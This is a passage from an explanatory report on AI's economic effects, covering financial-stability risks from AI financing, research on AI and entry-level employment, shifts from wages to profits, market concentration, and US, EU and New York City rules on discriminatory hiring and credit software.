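Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too far too fast. A pause gives people time to check whether a rumour is true and buyers time to enter the market. It is less useful when trading models are correlated, because models that process the same data in the same way after the pause will place the same orders. Pauses are also hard to use in banking, because a bank that suspends withdrawals confirms its customers' fear that they won't be able to get their money out.

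Nagaraj and Lee are more pessimistic. In their model, neither monitoring nor circuit breakers can replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. This result depends on their assumption that nobody can stop a harmful action once an agent has started it. That may be true of a cryptocurrency payment, but a bank can delay a large transfer.

The ECB's research calls for changes to market safeguards, better data on the use of AI and stronger oversight of critical suppliers. Better data would probably have to come first, since regulators can't limit reliance on one model without knowing who uses it. The FSB has drawn up sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, and planned to deliver the final version to G20 finance ministers and central bankers in October 2026. Such practices can make each firm more careful, but many firms may still choose the same supplier.

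### The borrowing behind the AI boom

The way companies finance AI could also set off a financial crisis, even if no bank or trader ever used it. Technology companies and their investors have spent enormous sums on data centres and chips, partly with borrowed money.

Barr gave the Federal Reserve's latest figures in the same speech (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026).

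| Type of financing | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt on the balance sheets of the seven largest AI firms | Over $800 billion expected by the end of 2026 |
| Obligations outside company balance sheets | Over $3 trillion at most |
| Shares that large cloud companies and chipmakers hold in AI developers and cloud start-ups | Over $100 billion |

The $3 trillion is the most the companies might have to pay, not a forecast of losses. It includes long-term data-centre leases and electricity contracts, which provide something useful in return. It also includes guarantees. Suppose a start-up borrows $10 billion against its chips, and a larger company guarantees that the chips will resell for at least $6 billion. If the start-up defaults and the chips sell for only $3 billion, the larger company owes the other $3 billion. Demand for AI would probably be weak then, so the larger company's own business would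 be suffering too. Barr warned that such arrangements make it harder for investors to tell who would bear a loss.

The investments are small for the companies that make them but essential for the start-ups, which use the money to buy chips and computing from those investors. If a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $1 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Barr said these start-ups eventually need revenue from customers to replace the investors' money.

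A fall in AI companies' share prices could spread through investors who have borrowed. Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $400 million to buy shares worth $500 million. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $450 million, and the fund has only $50 million of its own left. To get back to its original ratio of one dollar of its own for every five invested, it has to sell $200 million of shares, leaving it with $250 million. Those sales push prices down further and force other funds to sell. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, described a similar chain in which investors withdraw money from funds with large AI holdings, forcing those funds to sell. AI funding is also spreading from shares into debt, he said, so lenders would lose money too. People who feel poorer would then spend less, and companies would invest less.

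Barr was more concerned about heavily indebted hedge funds than about direct losses. He said debt still finances only a limited part of the boom and the largest banks have plenty of capital, but he told banks to keep watching their exposure to trading partners with large AI positions. The ECB also lists high AI valuations among the threats to financial stability in the euro area.

Barr and the Federal Reserve both compare the AI boom with the telecommunications boom that began in 1995. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay cable for internet traffic that arrived more slowly than expected, and many went bankrupt after 2000. The Federal Reserve found that large cloud companies' total investment and debt since 2020 have not yet surpassed the telecoms totals. This is only mildly reassuring, since the telecoms boom ended badly. Vujčić added that surges in initial public offerings have often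 coincided with market peaks.

The main argument that the spending is justified is customer demand. Amazon's cloud business reported sales of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39% more than a year earlier, according to a headline in EconoTimes. If customers keep buying computing at that rate, the new data centres will fill up, and the companies can repay what they borrowed. Barr himself expects that AI could raise productivity and living standards over time. Cloud sales are imperfect evidence because they include ordinary computing as well as AI, and because some buyers are start-ups spending investors' money.

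Even if AI proves as useful as its backers hope, investors may not profit. Competition could push down the price of computing until customers get most of the benefit. Much of the telecoms companies' buried cable did eventually carry internet traffic, but too late for many of the shareholders and lenders who had paid for it, and chips lose value much faster than cable.

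## Is AI widening gaps in work, income and power?

AI can shift income and influence from some people to others even if the investment boom ends well. Inside companies, AI tools have helped weaker and newer workers most, but American employers have hired fewer young people into jobs that AI can do. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused. Gaps in income and power depend more on who owns the technology, and most of the data on them are too coarse to isolate AI's effect.

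### Tools that help beginners most

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents working for a large software company. The company gave them an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that read each customer chat and suggested replies the agent could edit or ignore. Agents got it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

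The AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents solved 30% more, while the best became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant, because when an outage cut off its suggestions, they still did better than before they had it.

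*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where customer ratings rose most for weaker customer service agents. But the gap narrowed partly because the best agents got worse. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back within three days with the same problem. Agents handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each conversation when they used the AI assistant.

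Neither experiment shows what happens to pay or hiring. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on either, and point out that a firm might respond by hiring more novices or replacing them altogether. If a support centre needs 100 beginners to answer its customers and each becomes 30% more productive, 77 can do the same work. Unless the centre finds more work for the other 23, the tool will widen the gap between people who have such a job and people who can't get one, even as it narrows the gap between colleagues.

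### The missing beginners

The most discussed evidence of that second effect is a study of American payrolls, first published in 2025 as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and revised in August 2026. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for one in six American workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*, 2026). The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month (GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*).

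The researchers ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI, then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two-fifths with workers of the same age in the rest. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the other group. For every 100 jobs it had at the start, the exposed group now has 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 it would have if it had grown as fast as the other group. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%, according to the researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). About half of the gap comes from jobs that disappeared, and the rest from growth that the exposed group missed.

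Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample rose by about 6%. Companies seem to have cut hiring of beginners more than they laid people off. The declines are mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI is best at knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which is much of what a new graduate has to offer.

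There are several other possible causes. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and two papers found that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall between those two events. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence by economists at Stanford, adds that companies had overhired during the pandemic and that remote work makes beginners less attractive to employers, because they learn more slowly away from colleagues. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, blames a low hiring rate across the economy in *Class of 2026* (2026). A hiring slump hits young people hardest whatever its cause, because most older workers already have a job.

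Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for exposure to interest rates and for remote work, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Overhiring alone does not explain the gap either, because by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before many people used generative AI. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

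The timing of the decline among beginners is perhaps the best clue to whether AI caused it. According to SIEPR, the decline becomes notable only in 2024 when extra controls are added. AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline, because by then the models were much better and more companies used them. This also suggests that something else caused much of the earlier decline. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found in government records that hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. In the fifth of industries and states most exposed to AI, their employment fell by 12% over ten quarters, after statistical adjustment. An immediate drop is hard to attribute to AI, since few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

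In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a non-profit that promotes retraining, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, across workers of all ages, than past growth would predict. The institute extended the growth of 2005 to 2019 to the present, which gives about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, and subtracted the actual 31.9 million. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

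This comparison depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, the expected total would be about 1.1 million lower, and most of the shortfall would disappear. The institute names higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Its figures on job advertisements are slightly stronger evidence because they compare industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the broader economy.

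### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That averages about 5,000 a month, but monthly totals vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, recorded 38,579 such cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October.

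The count has no comparison group and could be too low or too high. It leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which appear to account for most of the adjustment, based on the payroll data. It includes any company that names AI as the reason, and a chief executive may prefer to blame AI rather than admit hiring too many people. Other companies may have cut staff to pay for AI, not because AI could do the work. Andy Challenger of the same firm said in April that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is".

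Goldman also found that parts of the economy that use more AI have weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. In June, the bank's modelling put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. The losses are in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. By October, Goldman also saw effects in finance, telecoms and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). But technology companies are also among those that expanded most in the pandemic, so this comparison doesn't rule out overhiring as an explanation.

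Goldman found that displaced workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, and that finding another job takes about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). When companies hire and fire few people, young people struggle to get a first job and dismissed workers struggle to get another.

AI has created jobs too. Goldman estimates that construction work connected with data centres employs 319,000 more people than the usual trend in construction would predict. But these jobs end when construction ends, and a marketing assistant in Chicago can't easily retrain as an electrician and move to Louisiana.

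### Studies that find no clear effect

Several studies have looked for damage in national data and found little or none.

- **Unemployment by occupation.** SIEPR compared the fifth of workers most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. Since 2022 their unemployment rates have risen by 0.77 and 0.85 percentage points, so the exposed workers did very slightly better.
- **The mix of occupations.** If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the most threatened occupations should shrink as a share of all work. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release (Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*). Their October 2026 analysis again found no clear employment signal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).
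- **Danish workplaces.** A large study that linked workers' use of AI to their employers found that it changed how people spent their time, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings, SIEPR reports.
- **New graduates.** Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026, the months when most graduates look for work. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates, with young people who had no degree, and with the four previous summers, and found no significant rise. Adding graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking didn't change the result.

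These findings conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. If a graduate who hoped to become a programmer takes a job in a shop, the unemployment rate does not rise, but programming, an occupation exposed to AI, employs one fewer person than it would have. Fairlie and Wu compare with recent summers, so they would also miss much of any harm that began in 2023 or 2024. New graduates' unemployment rate was 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before.

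If AI were quickly closing off entry-level work, we would expect to see at least some trace of it in the summer of 2026. AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations since about 2024, but by too little to move national unemployment. Goldman projects that the wave of AI layoffs will come later (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

Even a small loss of first jobs can have lasting effects on who gets ahead. Jenny Gordon, an Australian economist, argued in The Policymaker's *The biggest risks of AI don't come from it getting smarter* (2023) that when the professions offer fewer entry-level jobs, people with connections take more of those that remain. If a law firm cuts its trainee intake from thirty to five, for example, the children of the partners' friends may fill most of the places, leaving little room for applicants nobody there knows. The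 argument is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that AI is causing this.

### From wages to profits

Automation can also change how much of a company's income goes to workers. Suppose a call-centre company sells $10 million of services a year. It pays 100 employees $60,000 each, spends $2 million on rent and supplies, and keeps $2 million in profit. It then replaces 40 employees with software that costs $1 million a year. The software's seller spends $200,000 of that on extra staff and, for simplicity, has no other costs.

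| Income, in millions of dollars | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages at the call-centre company | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Wages at the software company | 0 | 0.2 |
| Profit at the call-centre company | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Profit at the software company | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Labour share (wages as a share of the total) | 75% | 48% |

Customers get the same service and total income is unchanged, but $2.2 million a year has moved from workers to the owners of the two companies.

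But if rival call centres buy the same software, competition may force all of them to cut prices, which gives customers some of the money. The 40 people may find other work, and the economy then produces more than before. Their pay in those jobs depends on how badly other employers need them. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, therefore argues that governments should aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. In a tight job market, he writes, workers are more likely to have several offers and can demand better wages (Irwin and Brown).

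Skill can also move from workers to owners. In the customer-support study, the assistant seemed to learn the best agents' habits and pass them on to the other agents. Previously, an employer could benefit from an agent's unusual skill at calming angry customers only by employing her. Once a model can imitate her, the employer keeps that benefit even if she leaves.

The national figures fit this account but hardly prove it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share in US non-farm businesses at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. However, most of the decline since the 1990s happened before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed it on globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of large, very profitable companies as well as on technology. The payroll study found no effect on base pay so far, though it did not cover bonuses or shares.

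It is also uncertain which workers would lose most. *Workforce in motion*, by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey, projects that about 11 million Americans may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. More than 70% of the declining jobs would be in the lower-paid two-fifths of the workforce, and roughly 60% of the growing ones in the better-paid two-fifths. Only one worker in seven could make the move with little or no retraining. That would widen the income gap considerably. At present, though, graduates and office workers are under pressure, while the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that Americans without degrees were having one of their best job markets in years (listed in Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*). For now, AI may be narrowing the gap between people with and without a degree.

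The gains to owners are easier to see, at least on paper. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Associated Press reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, although its share price has since swung widely. Such gains go mostly to people who were already rich. According to the Federal Reserve, the wealthiest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of household-held shares and investment funds. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

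Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so this wealth depends partly on how much income AI companies can eventually draw from other people's work. Anthropic's filing for the sale valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025. If AI companies collected 1% of that, they would take in $400 billion a year. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, reads the filing as a plan to perform virtually all such work, and sees no evidence that AI is replacing large numbers of knowledge workers or can do so. The filing describes the near-term opportunity as making those workers more productive. The difference matters a great deal for the labour share, because workers may be able to ask for higher pay if software makes them more productive, but not if it replaces them.

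### Who gets to use AI?

AI can't raise the income of people and companies that don't use it. A quarter of American workplaces now use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey that Goldman cites, but the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. More than half of workplaces with over 250 employees expect to use it within six months, while growth in AI use has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees. If AI makes companies more productive, this pattern will favour the large ones.

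The gap between countries is wider. Using data from its own products, Microsoft estimated that AI tools reached 24.7% of working-age people in the "Global North" (broadly, rich countries) and 14.1% in the "Global South" in the second half of 2025, up from 22.9% and 13.1% six months earlier. The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, which Microsoft described as a widening divide. But use grew by nearly 8% in both groups, so people in the North remained about 1.75 times as likely to use AI.

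Language adds to the disadvantage. Developers train LLMs mostly on English and a few other widely written languages, so the models tend to give less information and make more mistakes in other languages. Many languages also cost more to use. A model breaks text into short pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. If a message takes 30 tokens in English and 150 in another language, the person using the other language pays five times as much and waits longer for the answer. Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

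This gap, at least, has narrowed in newer models. When OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens in 2024, a sample sentence in Gujarati, an Indian language, went from 145 tokens to 33. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 also fell, from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens in under two years. AI can also help people work in a foreign language. In the customer-support study, the assistant improved agents' English, especially outside the United States. That opens up some jobs serving American customers, but it doesn't help people who need medical or legal advice in their own language.

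But access to AI doesn't guarantee a benefit. When researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant, the less skilled ones ended up with lower revenue and profits than similar entrepreneurs without it. According to SIEPR, they were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business, while the more successful ones picked out suggestions that did. The opposite happened in customer support. Support agents get suggested answers to problems their company has seen many times, whereas shopkeepers have to judge for themselves whether a suggestion is any good.

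### Chips, models and political money

Advanced AI models depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most such chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Computing power is also concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the capacity in the large AI computing clusters it knew of was in the United States and 15% in China. Companies' share of the capacity had grown from 40% in 2019 to 80%, while the share held by governments and universities had shrunk. These percentages are rough because Epoch's data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total.

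Goldman expects companies around the world to invest more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026, and spending on this scale keeps most competitors out. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with a million customers has to recover $1,000. Large companies may also have better data, because every customer who corrects a wrong answer gives the developer an example to learn from.

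This concentration could determine who keeps the savings in the earlier call-centre example. The software cost $1 million and replaced $2.4 million of wages. If only one company sold such software, it could raise the price to nearly $2.4 million, because the call centre would still save a little money, and rehiring and training 40 people would take months. Most of the savings would then go to the seller.

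Power over markets can become political power. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. That is 0.01% of what Goldman expects companies to invest in AI in 2026, so the industry could easily afford far more. But AI companies disagree about regulation, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stricter rules.

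Gordon worries more about influence over what people believe, since a few companies' search engines and social networks already shape what the public reads. Control within these companies can also be concentrated. Fortune reports that a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, that its trustees may not directly own the company's shares, and that a single share held through the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. This arrangement may protect the company from investors who care only about profit, but it also means the public can buy shares without gaining much say.

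Open-weight models are the main evidence against a lasting concentration of power. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. It had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on, not counting earlier research. Nvidia then lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day. The AI Index for 2025 found that, on a popular ranking by users, the best closed model's lead over the best open one had shrunk from 8% to 1.7% in about a year.

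A good open model limits what companies can charge for their own models. If the call-centre company could run an open model on rented computers for $300,000 a year, a seller asking for $2.4 million would lose the sale unless its model were far better. Universities and companies in poorer countries can also adapt an open model to a local language without asking permission.

Open models do much less to reduce the concentration of chips, because a small company will usually rent the computers that run them from one of the large cloud providers. Developers can also stop publishing their weights at any time. DeepSeek's low costs weakened the idea that only the richest companies can build good models, but if cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it, the companies that own the chips and data centres may gain.

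## What do laws and audits do about discriminatory systems?

Discrimination law in the United States and the European Union covers decisions made with software, but it is hard to use because rejected applicants rarely find out how the system treated anyone else. US federal agencies are abandoning cases about unintentional discrimination, and Colorado replaced the most ambitious state law before it took effect. The EU has postponed its main duties for hiring and credit systems until December 2027. New York City has required audits of some hiring tools since 2023, but few employers publish one, and a published audit can miss serious bias.

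### How a disparate-impact claim works

Suppose a company's screening software passes 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants. A rejected applicant who sues over disparate impact does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. In the traditional procedure, which Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, outlines, the case has three steps:

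1. The applicant shows a significant gap between the groups and identifies the specific practice that caused it. If the company also rejects everyone without a driving licence, she has to separate the effect of that rule from the software's.
2. The employer justifies the practice. It might produce records showing that people with higher scores went on to make fewer mistakes at work.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. A model that picks equally good workers but passes 30% of white and 27% of Black applicants would be a strong candidate.

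Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that this law suits résumé software well, although it dates from 1964, because its test is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law.

The first step is especially hard with software. An applicant knows about her own rejection, but she needs results for thousands of other people, which the employer or vendor holds. Even the plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday, who have lawyers and can ask a court to order disclosure, could not get the vendor's bias tests. An agency with the power to demand records can therefore make a large difference.

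### The four-fifths rule

For nearly 50 years, American agencies have used a rule of thumb to decide which gaps deserve attention. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and generally treat a result below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of disparate impact. In the example, the rates are 30% and 20%, so the software's ratio is 20/30, or 0.67, which is below the threshold.

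Software that fails is not necessarily illegal, because the employer may be able to justify using it. The gap may also be due to chance. If the software passes 3 of 10 white applicants and 2 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio is again 0.67, but one different decision would close the gap.

Passing the four-fifths rule proves just as little. If the software accepts 3,000 of 10,000 white applicants and 2,600 of 10,000 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.87, well above the 0.8 threshold, but a difference that large would almost never occur by chance. The rule is also easy to pass for systems that accept nearly everyone. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, GPT-3.5-turbo would have passed with a ratio of about 0.98, even though it rejected Black-named candidates at a higher rate.

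### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center. A president can't repeal laws Congress passed, so the agencies have been changing how they interpret those laws.

The change is most complete in lending. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adopted its proposed rule unchanged, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the rule (Husch Blackwell). Since 21 July, the bureau's regulations have stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact claims. Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, called the rule an open invitation to big banks and technology firms to discriminate, while the bureau argues that the Act never permitted such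 claims (Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*).

Mortgage lenders can still face these claims under the Fair Housing Act, so the rule matters most for credit cards, personal loans, most car loans and some small-business credit (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The rule also doesn't change state law, so a state can still pursue a student lender as Massachusetts pursued Earnest.

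In housing, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact regulations and leave disparate impact to the courts (Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026)). The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so tenants could still sue a company like SafeRent. But they should expect less help from HUD, which had already decided to prioritize intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

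In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's reading of the law on hiring is unconstitutional. It reasoned that liability for unequal results alone pressures employers to make decisions by race. The worry has some basis, because an employer with a ratio of 0.67 could raise it by quietly lowering the pass mark for Black applicants, which would be disparate treatment.

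But the office's proposed remedy would reach far beyond such cases. Knappenberger reports that it would presume hiring practices to be related to the job and let an employer defend them as merely convenient or helpful. It would also limit liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Software usually discriminates without intent. The developers of the hospital tool that underrated Black patients' needs had left race out of it, and an employer using a hiring tool with the same kind of flaw would probably not be liable under this test.

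The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. It has sent the proposal to the White House for review (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*), and the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027 (National Law Review). Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and neither step removes it. The Justice Department's opinion also does not bind the courts. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, and states can keep enforcing civil rights protections. Fourteen attorneys general announced in September that they would do so in housing, lending, employment and other fields, according to the civil rights group NFHA (2026).

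### Colorado, Connecticut and the fight over state law

Colorado passed America's first broad law on AI in important decisions in 2024. It would have given companies a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature delayed it and then replaced it. The new law, SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026, drops that duty (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about things such as jobs, housing and health care, requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)).

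Connecticut's SB 5, signed in late May 2026, takes a similar approach. Employers will have to tell applicants and employees when an automated tool is a "substantial factor" in a decision about them, and must state in mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part (CHRO Association). The layoff rule took effect on 1 October 2026, and the rules on employment decisions apply to systems deployed from 1 October 2027. The law does not require employers to assess risks or explicitly address algorithmic discrimination (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026).

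Notices solve part of the evidence problem. A woman who learns from a notice that software helped to reject her knows what to ask about, but she can't work out from it how the software treated other people.

The Trump administration considers even such laws too burdensome. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws. As of late November, Congress had not passed a law that does so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President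 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including outside audits, but would leave in place general laws and rules for companies that use AI. A state could probably still require an employer to audit its hiring software, but it might not be able to require an audit from the vendor that built it. Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, now wants stronger state laws to survive as well, and her party takes control of the House in January.

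### Europe's postponed duties and its right to object

The EU's AI Act classes software for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as high-risk. Companies that develop or use such systems will have duties on risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight (Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*). These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July that year postponed them (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for these uses, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and in 2028 for some other high-risk systems.

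The amended Act also widens the legal basis for using data on ethnicity to detect bias (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). European data-protection law tightly restricts the use of such data, but a bank can't check whether it refuses too many Roma applicants if it doesn't know who is Roma.

Until the new duties begin, Europeans can rely on ordinary discrimination law and on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can generally demand a human review, give their side and contest the result.

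In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A woman who had been refused by a lender asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. If the court had agreed, companies could have avoided Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another make the decision. Applicants would then have been left without an explanation, since a lender can't explain a score it did not calculate.

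SafeRent and Workday have both argued in American courts that their customers make the decisions. In the EU, under the SCHUFA ruling, an employee's sign-off makes little difference if a low score nearly always leads to a refusal. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice added, in an Austrian case about a refused mobile phone contract, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough.

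The right to object works best for individual mistakes, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, and is a poor way to discover discrimination. If a system underrates thousands of women by a few points, each woman may receive an accurate explanation of her own score without learning that men with similar finances scored higher.

### New York City's audits

Local Law 144 was meant to expose such patterns. Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, with the ratios calculated as in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows employers to keep using a tool even if the audit shows large disparities, although other laws may forbid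 it.

Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. In the law's first months, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on a wider search, which ended in November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). These audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

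In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The responsible city agency waits for complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

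The agency agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from a firm that conducts such audits. It declined to look into why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The agency said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it would be unlikely to see any while relying on a broken complaints line.

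### What an audit can miss

These figures don't show how many employers are breaking the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can use the same software, but only one needs an audit if only one gives the score more weight than any other factor. An employer without an audit may be ignoring the law, have concluded that its tool isn't covered, or not use such a tool. *Null Compliance* takes its name from this uncertainty.

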